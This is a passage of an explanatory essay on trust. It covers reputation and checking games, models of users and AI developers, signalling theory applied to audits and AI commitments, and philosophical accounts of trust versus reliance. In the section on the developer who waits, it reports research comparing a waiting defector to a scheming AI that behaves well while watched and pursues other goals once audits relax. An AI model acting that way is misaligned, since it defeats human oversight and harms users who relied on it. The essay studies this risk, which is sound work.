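Reputation models are more hopeful than this suggests, because a dishonest company has to treat customers well to pass as honest. Suppose a fixed number of customers with Alice's payoffs deal with Bobble in turn, each seeing how it treated the others, and Bobble values all money equally. The last customer should trust Bobble only if she thinks the chance that it is honest is at least 0.8. The customer before her needs a chance of only 0.64, because a dishonest Bobble will sometimes honour her trust to get at the last customer's savings, which raises her overall chance of good treatment to 0.8. Each further customer lowers the requirement by another factor of 0.8. With eleven customers to go it is below 0.09, so the first of them could sensibly hand over her savings even if she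 was 90% sure that Bobble was dishonest. The risk is greatest for the last few customers, and real customers seldom know whether they are among them.

The pretence can go on much longer when there is no known end. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that can put in high or low effort, and customers who order a customized product only if they expect high effort. If there is any chance that the firm is of a type that always works hard, a patient ordinary firm can imitate that type. Each time customers expect low effort and get high effort, they think it more likely that the firm is the hard-working type. After a few such surprises, they start ordering the customized product. A good record therefore matters, because it persuades customers who would otherwise have expected low effort. But they may be wrong about the firm's type, and the firm can later "milk" the reputation it has built.

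### Trust as checking less

The trustors in these models can see without effort what the trustee did. Alice would have to read statements, compare prices and perhaps hire an accountant to find out. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust exists largely to save this kind of effort, by sparing people from thinking through everything another person might do. Han and colleagues turned this idea into a strategy that could compete with other strategies.

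In the game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff. A tit-for-tat player checks in every round. A *trust-based cooperator* starts the same way but keeps a tally of the partner's cooperative moves minus the defections. When the tally reaches a threshold, she keeps cooperating and checks only with a fixed probability. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat.

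Checking less often can save her a lot. Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is 5, the probability of checking after that is 0.1, and each check reduces her payoff by 1. With a partner who always cooperates, she makes 5 checks and then 45 × 0.1 = 4.5 more on average. She therefore loses 9.5/50, or 0.19 a round, to checking, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. The risk is that a partner who began cheating as soon as she relaxed would go undetected for about ten rounds on average.

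Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players to see when such a strategy would spread. Players tended to copy whoever was doing better and very occasionally tried something new. They had five strategies to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, play the trust-based strategy, or build up trust in order to exploit it. In the standard setting, the game lasted 50 rounds on average, with a threshold of 3 and a checking probability of 0.25.

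When checking was free, tit-for-tat and trust-based cooperation both did well. As the cost of checking rose, tit-for-tat declined sharply, and the trust-based strategy was the most common up to a cost of about 0.3. Above that, the population mostly defected. Adding the trust-based strategies still increased cooperation at much higher costs, including when a check cost about as much as cooperating.

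*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies players who make mistakes, sometimes defecting when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse. Mistakes are bad for tit-for-tat, because one slip provokes retaliation, which provokes more. Trust-based players often avoid this cycle because they do not notice slips in the rounds they do not check. They remained fairly common when 5% of moves were mistakes, and in the game described above they helped cooperation most at error rates of 2% to 3%. The result is relevant to software, which often makes unintended mistakes. Where the temptation to defect was weak and nobody made mistakes, trust added little, because players who always cooperated did well without losing any of their payoff to checks.

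Perret and colleagues also propose measuring trust by how often a person declines to spend time, effort or money on a check. This avoids questionnaires and separates trust from use, since someone may use an assistant every day and verify everything it does. But skipping a check, like engaging an autopilot, is an act of reliance, and a person may do it more because of a deadline than because of trust. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary how burdensome checking is.

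### Developers who respond to their users

The players in these simulations all choose from the same strategies, whereas Alice and Bobble have different choices. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, therefore modelled two populations, users and AI developers. A developer makes either safe or unsafe systems. Users follow one of five strategies:

- *Always adopt*, without checking.
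- *Never adopt*.
- *Tit-for-tat*, which means adopting at first, checking every round, and staying away after an unsafe one.
- *Trusting*, which starts as tit-for-tat but, after a run of safe rounds, adopts regardless and checks only occasionally.
- *Distrusting*, which starts as tit-for-tat but, after a run of unsafe rounds, stays away and checks only occasionally.

In one of their main settings, a pair interacts for 10 rounds, a run is 3 rounds long, and occasional checks happen with probability 0.25. A safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 from adoption, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, or pays a penalty of 0.1 if users adopt an unsafe one. If a check costs 0.5, the formulas of Bashir and colleagues give these average payoffs per round, with the user's first and the developer's second:

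| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00, 3.50 | −0.80, 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0, −0.50 | 0, 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50, 3.50 | −0.58, 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76, 3.50 | −0.58, 0.39 |
| Distrusting | 3.50, 3.50 | −0.32, 0.39 |

If users always adopt the system, the developer gets the same income from them whether it is safe or not. The developer therefore chooses safety only if the penalty for an unsafe system is larger than the cost of making it safe. Here the penalty is 0.1 and safety costs 0.5, so the developer earns more by being unsafe. If users check, an unsafe developer loses them after one round and earns 0.39 instead of 3.9.

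Not every user has to check. If all users adopt at first and a share *x* of them never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9*x* + 0.39(1 − *x*), which is less than 3.5 as long as *x* is below about 0.89. In this setting, if 12% of users checked, they would protect the rest with almost no help from the penalty. But when developers are safe, a user who stops checking raises her payoff from 3.50 to 4.00. Each user would therefore rather leave the checking to others, and if too many do, developers go back to making unsafe systems.

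Bashir and colleagues let more successful strategies spread in both populations and single out three long-run outcomes. In the first, developers are unsafe and nobody adopts their systems, which is stable whenever unsafe systems do users net harm. In the second, developers are unsafe and everyone adopts anyway, which requires that even unsafe systems be of some use and that the penalty be smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, developers are safe and everyone adopts, which is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. When unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is large, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and which one the populations reach depends on where they start.

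The paper concludes that a good outcome needs both meaningful penalties and users who can check without much difficulty, though the two play different roles in its model. In the stable safe outcome, nobody checks and the penalty alone keeps developers safe. A population in which everyone checks and all developers are safe is never stable. Checking affects whether users and developers reach a good outcome, and how long good behaviour lasts where the penalty is too weak to secure it.

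The simulations with a penalty of 0.1 show this second effect. When checking lowered users' payoffs only slightly, developers quickly became safe. When it lowered them by 0.5, the populations repeated a cycle in which users checked less, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. When it lowered them by 1, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and adoption collapsed.

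Developers kept making safe systems at higher checking costs when simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Many developers still made safe systems when a check cost 1, and safe systems disappeared only at a cost of 2. When the learners tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers made safe systems even at that cost. Random experimenting keeps some users checking even when they don't gain from it, which benefits everyone else.

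The model's penalty is more dependable than most real ones because it falls on every unsafe developer whose system users adopt, even if no user has checked. If a regulator caught only one unsafe developer in twenty, the fine would have to be more than twenty times the cost of safety to have the same effect. The penalty might then work only if users, journalists or auditors made low-cost checks, which would support the paper's conclusion more strongly than its own equations do.

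### The developer who waits

A more serious limitation is that each developer in the model is either safe in every round with a given user or unsafe in every round, so the user learns which from a single check. A trusting user's later checks cost her money and never find anything, because no developer behaves well until she relaxes and then changes. A user who checked only the first round would do better than one who followed the trusting strategy. The model reasonably explains why users should check each developer they meet, but Alice can't use it to decide whether to keep checking Bobble after two hundred good transfers.

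Han and colleagues included a *trust-based defector*, a player that cooperates until the tally reaches the threshold and then always defects. They made the test hard by assuming that this player knows exactly when its partner will relax. A real company would have to work that out, perhaps from data on its customers' habits.

Waiting to defect until trust is established works better than staying honest only if the trustor rarely checks after that point. With a threshold of 3 in a 50-round game, 47 rounds remain once trust is established. If the trustor checks one round in four, the defector gets 2 a round for four rounds on average before she notices, and then nothing, for a total of 8. An honest partner would earn about 47 over the 47 rounds. If she checks one round in fifty, the defector can expect about 61, which is more than an honest partner would earn.

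The simulations support this. Trust-based cooperation did best when trustors checked at a moderate rate, except when checking had no cost. If they checked too rarely, the trust-based defector took over at moderate checking costs. When checking costs were low and trustors checked too rarely, having trust-based strategies in the population reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat players would have caught the defectors.

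Trust-based cooperation also depended on the stakes. In games of about 20 rounds, it was common when the stakes were moderate. When Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by 1,000, it almost vanished and the trust-based defector dominated. They explain that one successful betrayal is then worth a lot, and a short relationship leaves too little time to make up the loss. The trust threshold doesn't change if gains and losses grow in proportion, so part of the effect probably comes from how the simulated players learn, since they copy success more reliably when the differences in payoff are larger. In longer games, trust-based cooperation also survived at high stakes.

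Perret and colleagues kept the waiting player in their later model and compared it to a scheming AI, one that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once people stop watching closely. In this comparison, the AI system takes the developer's place, and checking it means auditing it. The comparison is useful, but the model leaves out several possibilities. It assumes that lost trust never returns, so no player can apologise, behave well for a while and cheat again. It also fixes the threshold and the rate of checking, although a population that met many cheats would presumably become more careful. Finally, it makes all players equally good at checking, whereas an AI might verify a person's actions with little effort and predict when she will stop verifying its own.

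Alice should keep making some checks for as long as Bobble can steal from her, and make them at times it can't predict. If she audits only in January, Bobble can predict that she won't check during the other eleven months, and steal then.

### Whether people consider incentives

These models describe which choices would be profitable, but people may trust for other reasons. Razin and Feigh tested how well payoffs predict people's choices, using data from an earlier competition in which 116 students played 240 different games for money. They kept the 106 games in which the first player stood to gain if their trust was honoured and to lose if it was betrayed.

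The simplest way to predict play is to assume that both players care only about their own payoffs and reason backwards from the last move. This prediction accounted for 97.6% of the variation in how often trustees honoured trust, and 75.3% of the variation in how often trustors gave it. The first figure strongly supports the view that people honour trust when it is in their interest. It would probably be lower if Razin and Feigh had kept only games in which the trustee stood to gain by cheating, because trustees are easy to predict when honesty earns them the most.

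Trustors were harder to predict, and overall they trusted more than the simple theory implied. Two measures predicted their choices better. One was the trustee's *commitment*, or how far the trustee's own payoffs favoured honouring trust. The other was a *trust index* adapted from the psychologist John Gottman's work on couples, which Razin and Feigh offer as an alternative to the usual game-theoretic reasoning. In these games, the trustor's payoff for walking away didn't depend on what the trustee would have done, so the index reduces to *G*/(*L* + *G*), which is 1 minus the trust threshold. Alice's index would be 0.2. The students therefore trusted more when they needed less confidence to do so and when the trustee had more reason to honour trust. A trustor who is unsure of the trustee and considers his incentives would do the same.

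In a second experiment, 60 people each read eight scenarios, half involving another person and half a machine. For example, they had to decide whether to let a stranger watch their luggage or whether to follow a robot's directions in a fire. Backward reasoning now explained only 55.6% of the variation in their decisions. A model that used, in order, the gain from cooperation, the trustee's commitment and the trust index classified 70% of the decisions correctly. More complicated models reached 92% or even 100% on the data used to build them but made many more errors on new cases, as expected with only about 480 decisions to learn from. The results for people and machines were very similar, which suggests that participants were willing to reason about a machine's payoffs much as they would about a person's.

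But the participants had a table for each scenario showing what both sides would gain or lose, and they had practised reading it. Alice has no such table for Bobble, and if Bobble is dishonest, it has good reason to give her a false one.

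## Trust as the reading of signals

Alice can see Bobble's website, its promises, its record with her and perhaps an auditor's certificate, but not whether it is honest or what payoffs might tempt it. Signalling theorists argue that trustors always have to infer trustworthiness from observable evidence like this, and that an untrustworthy party has a motive to produce the same evidence. Alice should therefore ask of each piece of evidence whether a dishonest company would also have found it worthwhile to produce.

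This view is strongest where the other two run into trouble. Someone who only counts successes can't distinguish two hundred honest transfers from two hundred staged ones. Someone who reasons from incentives has to learn the other party's payoffs, often from that party. In both cases the evidence is weak because a dishonest Bobble could easily produce it. The signalling view also explains how strangers can trust each other. It doesn't depend on why someone is trustworthy, which could be honesty, concern for the future, or laziness if cheating takes effort.

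A *signal* is a display that exists because of its effect on observers, such as a company's pledge to keep its customers' money safe. A *cue* carries information but did not arise to inform. For example, the sound of footsteps reveals that someone is coming. Cues can turn into signals. If customers notice that careful developers tend to keep long lists of known faults, careless developers may start publishing long lists too.

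### Spence's model and the separating condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard model of signaling, in which employers cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. In its simplest version, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and education adds nothing to what they produce. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1, in money and effort, and a more productive worker ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

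Workers gain nothing from studying beyond *y*\*, so each gets either *y*\* units of education or none. Getting *y*\* units raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less productive worker *y*\* and a more productive worker *y*\*/2, so it is worthwhile for the first only if *y*\* is below 1 and for the second only if *y*\* is below 2. If employers set *y*\* between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study. Employers then find that educated workers do produce more, so they have no reason to change what they pay. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*.

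The same reasoning gives a general test, the *separating condition*. A signal separates the trustworthy from the untrustworthy if being trusted is worth more than the signal costs the trustworthy but less than it costs the untrustworthy. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to any AI developer. An independent audit costs a sound developer 2 but an unsound one 12, because the unsound developer must first repair its system or hide the faults from the auditor. Either could publish a reassuring statement for 0.1, so only the audit separates them.

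| Signal | Sound developer's net gain | Unsound developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Reassuring statement | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |

Customers can rely on the audit because only the sound developer pays for it, but they learn nothing from the statement because both developers publish it. How far customers can rely on the audit depends on how much being trusted is worth, as well as on the auditor. If the market grows until being trusted is worth 15, the unsound developer gains 3 by paying for the audit, and customers can no longer use the certificate to tell the two developers apart.

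The condition is harder to meet in Alice's case because a thief gains more from her trust than an honest company does. One year's access to her savings is worth $25,000 to Bobble if it is honest and $150,000 if it is dishonest. A signal that separates the two must therefore cost an honest Bobble less than $25,000 and a dishonest one more than $150,000.

A longer relationship lets an honest Bobble spend more to show that it is honest. If it expects ten years of business with Alice, her trust is worth 250 to it, so it could afford to spend 200 that it will never get back. A thief who spent the same amount and stole in the first year would lose 50. But a thief who was willing to behave for nine years would earn 225 and then steal 150, taking in 375 after spending 200. Such spending therefore deters only thieves who plan to steal early.

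Signalling can also waste money. Suppose that 40% of Spence's workers are less productive, and employers require 1.2 units of education. The more productive workers pay 0.6 to earn 2, which leaves them 1.4, and the others earn 1. If nobody studied, employers would pay everyone the average product, 1.6, and all the workers would be better off. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because disclosure may cost more than it is worth to society. Audits can be better value than education is in this model, because a good signal makes a deal possible when Alice would otherwise walk away from every company.

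Few signals perfectly separate sound developers from unsound ones. Suppose that 90% of sound developers and 10% of unsound ones obtain a certificate. If half of all developers are sound, a certified developer is sound with probability 0.9, which is above Alice's threshold of 0.8. If only one in ten is sound, the probability falls to 0.5, and she should not rely on the developer. The more unsound developers there are, the more reliable a signal has to be. A second, equally reliable certificate with independent errors would raise the probability back to 0.9.

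### Taxi drivers and their impostors

In their chapter "Trust in Signs", Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who had defined trust as a forecast, applied this theory to trust. According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, they distinguished the primary problem of whether to trust a person from the "secondary problem of trust", whether to trust the signs that the person is trustworthy. In their terms, a *mimic* is someone who deliberately displays a sign of a quality he lacks. Hiding a bad sign, such as a gang tattoo, also counts as mimicry.

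The secondary problem arises even with a trustee who has an excellent record. When the Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros for £200,000, a trainee at the bank asked how the manager could be sure who was calling, since a voice is easy to imitate. The manager knew that the shipowner could be trusted to repay the money, but he also needed to know that the caller was the shipowner. Alice faces the same question when she opens an app with Bobble's name on it, because Bobble's two hundred good transfers are no evidence about a company that has copied its logo.

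In *Streetwise*, Gambetta and Hamill studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York to see how people solve these problems when mistakes are dangerous. A New York driver might meet 20 to 25 new people in a working day and seldom see any of them again. Between 1990 and May 2002, passengers and others murdered at least 250 of the city's livery cab drivers. In Belfast, drivers also feared terrorists and sectarian attacks. Drivers had a few moments to decide whether someone at the kerb was a customer or a villain posing as one.

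Möllering (2006), in a review of the book, reports that drivers preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white people to black people, single passengers to groups, and people they knew to strangers. They would rather pick up someone who had telephoned than someone who hailed them in the street. They also preferred passengers who seemed wealthy, calm, candid and absorbed in their own affairs to those who seemed shifty or asked a lot of questions. In Belfast, Catholic drivers preferred Catholics and Protestant drivers preferred Protestants. Some judgements depended on local knowledge. Belfast drivers were suspicious of a sober passenger on a Saturday night, and New York drivers particularly dreaded teenage girls.

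Drivers preferred to stop at well-lit corners, so genuine passengers waited there, and robbers learned to do the same. Gambetta and Hamill therefore expected drivers to discount anything a robber could easily copy, such as a smile, a necklace with a cross or a T-shirt with a peaceful slogan. They expected drivers to give more weight to a familiar face, a physical disability or the respectability of the building the passenger had just left. When appearance revealed too little, such as the religion of a young man in Belfast, they expected the driver to ask questions that an impostor would find hard to answer. They concluded that drivers do reason this way, even though many describe their judgements as gut feelings. Several signs together persuaded drivers more than any one alone, partly because an impostor would have to fake them all.

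Many of the things drivers relied on were cues, which honest passengers display without effort. A young male robber, for example, would find it very hard to look like a middle-aged woman, but a real one doesn't have to try. People whose cues count against them have to go to the trouble of sending signals that others don't need. The black academic Lawrence Otis Graham bought copies of the *Wall Street Journal* to wave at taxis. Black footballers in London had white friends hail cabs for them at night, while others had to walk home.

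Some of the cues may also have been worthless. A prejudiced driver can be wrong about which passengers are dangerous, and if he never picks them up, he won't discover his mistake. Similarly, the operator who switches off an automatic controller never sees that it has improved. Interviews can show what drivers look for, but measuring their accuracy would require evidence of how the passengers they refused would have behaved.

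Möllering objects on different grounds that the signs always left drivers with some uncertainty, and that drivers spoke of having to "shut off" some risks and try not to think about them. He regards screening passengers as risk management, like a driver's other precautions, and thinks trust begins where these predictions end. Signalling theorists can reply that a driver who has raised his estimate above his threshold should still expect some risk. It is harder to decide whether ignoring that risk is a separate attitude that should be called trust, and researchers cannot decide this from interviews about passengers' appearance.

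### Recognising a trustworthy institution

Suppose two organisations ask a hospital patient for her medical records to train an AI system. Both promise to protect her privacy, but one will keep its promise and the other will sell the data. If they publish the same assurances, she can't tell them apart and may refuse both. Researchers on health data call this the *trustworthiness recognition problem*. It also hurts the honest organisation, because being trustworthy doesn't win it cooperation if nobody can tell.

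These researchers compare the situation to a *contract game*. Principals control something valuable, in this case data, and agents provide a service in return for it. An agent does best by providing a poor, low-effort service for a large reward, and a principal does best by getting a good service for a small one. In the game's equilibrium, principals deal selectively with high-quality agents and set up barriers to keep others out. Otherwise, they hand over resources without getting enough back to replace them, and the arrangement eventually collapses. Language makes selection difficult because a low-quality agent can describe itself as a high-quality one.

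Hygiene ratings for British restaurants are an example of a barrier. Restaurants have to undergo inspections, and each receives a rating from 0 (urgent improvement is required) to 5 under a scheme run by the Food Standards Agency. Many display the rating in the window. The sticker costs practically nothing, but a restaurant has to invest in hygiene to earn a 5, and one with a dirty kitchen would have to spend more to get there. Customers therefore need to trust the agency instead of the restaurant's own account of its kitchen.

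For AI in health care, the researchers propose that developers accept the burdens of openness by disclosing their training data and its biases, explaining how a system reaches its recommendations, and answering questions from the people affected in terms those people can use. The separating condition helps show which of these burdens matter. Writing a long document takes a careful developer about as much work as a careless one, so its length is poor evidence of care. Scrutiny hurts a careless developer more, because critics will find more wrong with its system. Openness therefore separates careful developers from careless ones only if it lets informed outsiders find faults and gives them a reason to look.

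The proposal's supporters themselves raise two objections to it. The first is that a signal covers only what it measures. Customers can't tell from a hygiene rating of 5 whether the food is good, whether the supply chain is sustainable or what kind of person the chef is. The second is that measuring can change behaviour in unwelcome ways. For example, the Food Standards Agency's policy of publishing all its papers may have led staff to write less down and hold more informal discussions.

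The other objection is that institutions may not know their own motives. An engineer might build a diagnostic system to relieve overworked doctors and also play down its poor training data to help her career. She could still sincerely describe herself as trustworthy. The suggested remedy is to make developers explain particular decisions, as clinicians must in malpractice cases. That would help outsiders check what the engineer did about the poor data, but it would be less useful for finding out why she did it, because people can be sincerely wrong about their own motives.

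### Help as a signal of stake

An audit mostly concerns what a developer can do and has done. Alice also wants to know whether Bobble cares what happens to her. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) models how one party might show this by making sacrifices to help the other. Its example is the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Martu women who hunt well give away a higher proportion of their catch than less skilled hunters do, but they don't get more meat back. The women explain that sharing creates friendship and trust, so a woman who goes hunting can expect a friend to look after her children.

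In the model, a sender first decides whether to help a receiver, at a cost *c* to itself and a benefit *b* to her. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender. Without trust, each gets *P*. If the sender repays her trust, each gets *R*. If it betrays her, it gets *T* and she gets *S*. The sender's *stake* in her, *V*, is the weight it gives to her payoff compared with its own, from −1 for an enemy to 1 for someone who values her welfare as much as its own. The sender repays trust when

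*V* > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

In Alice's original deal, *P* is 0, *R* is 25, *T* is 150 and *S* is −100. Bobble would prefer honesty only if its stake were greater than 125/125 = 1. Even a company that valued Alice's money exactly as much as its own would have no reason to prefer honesty, because the theft only moves money between them and their total is 50 either way.

Suppose instead that a thief would lose most of the stolen money in hiding it, so that *T* is only 50. The required stake falls to 0.2. Bobble can now offer Alice a gift that costs it 60 and is worth 60 to her. A trustworthy sender gives it if *V*(*b* + *R* − *P*) + (*R* − *P*) is greater than *c*, and an untrustworthy one if *V*(*b* + *S* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*) is. These formulas give the following results:

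| Bobble's stake in Alice | Value to Bobble of giving and being trusted, before the cost of 60 | Does it give? | If trusted, does it repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 50.5 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 50 | No | No |
| −0.5 | 70 | Yes | No |

The gift distinguishes a company that cares a good deal about Alice from one that is indifferent to her. But she would overlook the company with a stake of 0.3, which would have been honest but finds the gift too expensive. She would also be fooled by the enemy, which pays for the gift because it gains both her money and satisfaction from her loss. Barclay and colleagues show that a signal expensive enough to deter every untrustworthy sender may also deter some trustworthy ones.

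If nobody is hostile, the model predicts signalling only when the sender is tempted to betray the receiver and betrayal would leave her worse off than if she had not trusted. A mother faces this situation when she leaves a toddler with someone who would rather sleep. Economists call such payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Alice's choice has the same form. Nobody needs a signal before helping to put out a fire that threatens the whole village, because everyone already wants to help.

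Once some people might gain from another's harm, signalling becomes likely in other situations, including joint hunts in which each hunter does best if both stick to the plan. It remains unlikely in *Snowdrift Games*, such as some cases of gathering firewood, where the sender is tempted to shirk but the receiver would rather be let down than have neither side do anything. A sender who cares somewhat about the receiver doesn't much mind exploiting her, because she still does reasonably well, so only a very burdensome signal would deter exploitation. The model also predicts that when two parties value each other equally, signals pass mainly between those with a moderate stake in each other. Those with a high stake trust without asking for a signal, and those with a low stake aren't willing to take on the burden of sending one.

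In the model, a gift can signal regard for the receiver even if it brings them no benefit, as an expensive bouquet might in courtship. The two parties don't have to meet again either, since a relative may care about someone's welfare without expecting further dealings. But the model treats the sender as a single agent with a settled regard for the receiver, and a company's regard for its customers may change with its managers or finances. A free month of Bobble's service would be weak evidence of such regard, because a company planning to steal $150,000 would willingly offer a month that cost $500 to provide.

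### What AI developers can credibly show

Many AI developers have published ethical principles. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that these statements can't signal ethical intent on their own, because they are informative only if the developers who make them reliably behave differently from those who don't. Although the employees who wrote the principles may have been sincere, customers learn little about what the company will do unless something inside or outside it makes managers follow them.

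In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked for more convincing signals. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its word, and describes four ways to make a signal costly. The last column of the table shows how the separating condition applies to each.

| Kind of cost | Example for AI | When the sender pays | Would an untrustworthy developer pay more? |
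|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public commitment to test models | If it breaks the commitment | Yes, if others are likely to find out |
| Sunk costs | Licensing, registration or large test facilities | At the start | Only if bad conduct makes the licence harder to get or the facility less useful |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification, or accounting for chips in data centres | For as long as the arrangement lasts | Yes, if the checks would expose or prevent misconduct |
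| Reducible costs | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | At the start, with some of it recovered later | Yes, if only developers that use what they learn recover the money |

Spending alone is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. A rich, careless developer can build an impressive testing centre and ignore its results, while a small, careful one may not be able to afford one. Investment in interpretable models is a more promising signal, because only developers that use the models to find faults get some of their money back.

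A public commitment can turn a cheap statement into a useful signal. Suppose the reassuring statement that cost either developer 0.1 now includes a promise to have every model tested by outsiders before release, and a developer caught breaking the promise loses 30 in business. An unsound developer that plans to break it expects to lose 15.1 if the chance of being caught is 50%, which is more than the 10 it gains from being trusted. If the chance is 20%, it expects to lose only 6.1, so it will make the promise too. The promise therefore separates the two developers only if outsiders can recognise a breach and have at least about a one-in-three chance of catching it. A vague promise to test "appropriately" is hard to break, and a developer that can rewrite its policy whenever it becomes inconvenient may never have to break it.

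Competition can stop honest developers from signalling. Rosenstock cites an argument that even well-meaning companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. A developer that pays for careful audits while its rivals don't may lose its customers before they learn to value the difference. A government could solve this by making audits compulsory. Customers would then need to see the results, because every developer would have an audit.

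Rosenstock notes that companies can mislead people with accurate results by advertising a product's good score on one measure and leaving out its poor scores on related ones. They can also present their findings through academic channels, where readers assume the speaker wants to inform them rather than sell them something. Such practices can last because developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and because most people gain by believing what they read as long as serious deception is rare. A shopper who finds that a bag of rice labelled 5 kg weighs only 2 kg stops trusting that shop, but she still relies on weights in kilograms when she shops elsewhere.

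Signals also stop being reliable when people start to treat them as targets, an effect known as Goodhart's law. When the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, people began to breed cobras. If customers choose AI systems by a fairness score, developers have reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which may do little for fairness. Rosenstock suggests relying on a variety of measures because it is harder to satisfy them all without the quality they are supposed to indicate, a difficulty the New York robber also faced when drivers looked at several things at once.

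Technology also changes how hard a signal is to fake. Biologists have debated whether the burden of producing a signal keeps animals honest since Amotz Zahavi proposed the idea as his handicap principle. Among people, a thoughtful letter used to show that the writer had spent time on it. Now that a language model can draft one in seconds, readers treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as poorer evidence of the sender's character. Anything Bobble's assistant writes about itself is poor evidence for the same reason. It can produce a warm and detailed account of how carefully it looks after Alice's savings, at almost no cost to Bobble, whether or not the account is true.

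## The view that trust is more than prediction

Many philosophers reject Gambetta's definition of trust as a forecast. They accept that people usually expect those they trust to behave well, but think trust also requires something else, and they disagree about what.

### Disappointment and betrayal

Immanuel Kant reportedly took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could plan around it. According to *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023), philosophers have used this example to separate trust from reliance since Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). If Kant had stayed in bed one day and a neighbour had missed an appointment as a result, she would have been disappointed, but she could hardly have accused him of betrayal, since he had promised her nothing and may not have known that she depended on him. But she could reasonably feel betrayed by a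 friend who promised to fetch her and didn't bother.

The example is awkward for anyone who defines trust as a high enough probability that someone will act as expected. The neighbour may have been surer that Kant would take his walk than that her friend would keep the promise, and by that definition she would have trusted Kant more.

Baier thought the missing element was goodwill. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes her description of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Karen Jones developed the idea in 1996, making optimism about the other person's goodwill central to trust. On this view, the neighbour trusts her friend because she expects that he cares about her and will come for that reason.

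Richard Holton had already described a difficulty for this view in 1994. A confidence trickster who tells a widow a sad story relies on her goodwill and may predict it very accurately, but he doesn't trust her. Holton thought that trust also requires a *participant stance*, which means treating the other person as someone it would be appropriate to feel gratitude or resentment toward. The trickster doesn't take this stance toward the widow, so if she refuses him, his plan has failed but he has no grievance against her.

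Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment, arguing that to trust someone is to rely on him to keep a commitment he has. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with a customer who buys coffee at the same shop every morning. The owner may order milk expecting him to come, but the customer betrays nobody by staying at home, because he never committed to coming. Hawley's account also covers distrust, which involves believing that someone has a commitment and refusing to rely on him to keep it. Thinking that someone is unlikely to do something is not enough for distrust. The owner doesn't distrust a stranger walking past the shop, even though the stranger is unlikely to come in.

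Russell Hardin's account, known as *encapsulated interest*, stays closest to prediction. Alice trusts Bobble if she believes that it counts her interests among its own, typically because it wants their relationship to continue. Her trust is still a forecast of what Bobble will do, but the forecast has to rest on that belief. It would count as trust if she expected Bobble to be honest because it hopes for ten more years of her business, but not if she expected it to leave her savings alone only because it would otherwise forfeit $200,000.

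### The employer who fears the law

*In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a 2020 paper of the same name by the philosopher Mark Ryan, who borrows an example from Nancy Potter. In the example, a sexist employer treats his female employees well because he fears legal penalties. He has never mistreated them, and they can confidently predict that he won't. Ryan thinks they may call him reliable but not trustworthy. If he did mistreat them, he would disappoint but not betray them, because they had never trusted him.

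The philosophers who add something to prediction would not all agree with Ryan about this case:

| Account | What reliance needs to become trust | Do the women trust the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and Jones | An expectation of goodwill | No, because they expect none |
| Holton | A participant stance | Only if they rely on him in that spirit |
| Hawley | A belief that he will keep a commitment he has | Yes, if they think he is committed to treating staff fairly, because his motive doesn't matter |
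| Hardin | A belief that he counts their interests among his own | No, as long as only the law restrains him |

Someone who thinks trust is a prediction can explain much of the women's reluctance to trust their employer. The government might repeal the law, or he might be alone with one of them. They should therefore be less sure of him than of an employer who respects them, even if the two men have identical records.

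Suppose the women know that the penalties will last and that every offence will come to light, so both employers are equally predictable. Most people would probably still rather work for the one who respects them, and would hesitate to say that they trusted the other. They care what an employer thinks of them, apart from what he will do. This is the best case for the richer concept of trust, because no change in what they predict would remove the difference between the two employers.

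People also sometimes trust someone they doubt will behave well. A mother may leave her teenage son in charge of the house, despite her doubts, in the hope that he will become more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*. A defender of the trust threshold could count teaching him responsibility as part of the gain, so the mother could trust him at a lower probability of good behavior. That explains why she might sensibly leave him in charge, but not why she would feel betrayed if he wrecked the house.

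### Ryan's case against trusting AI

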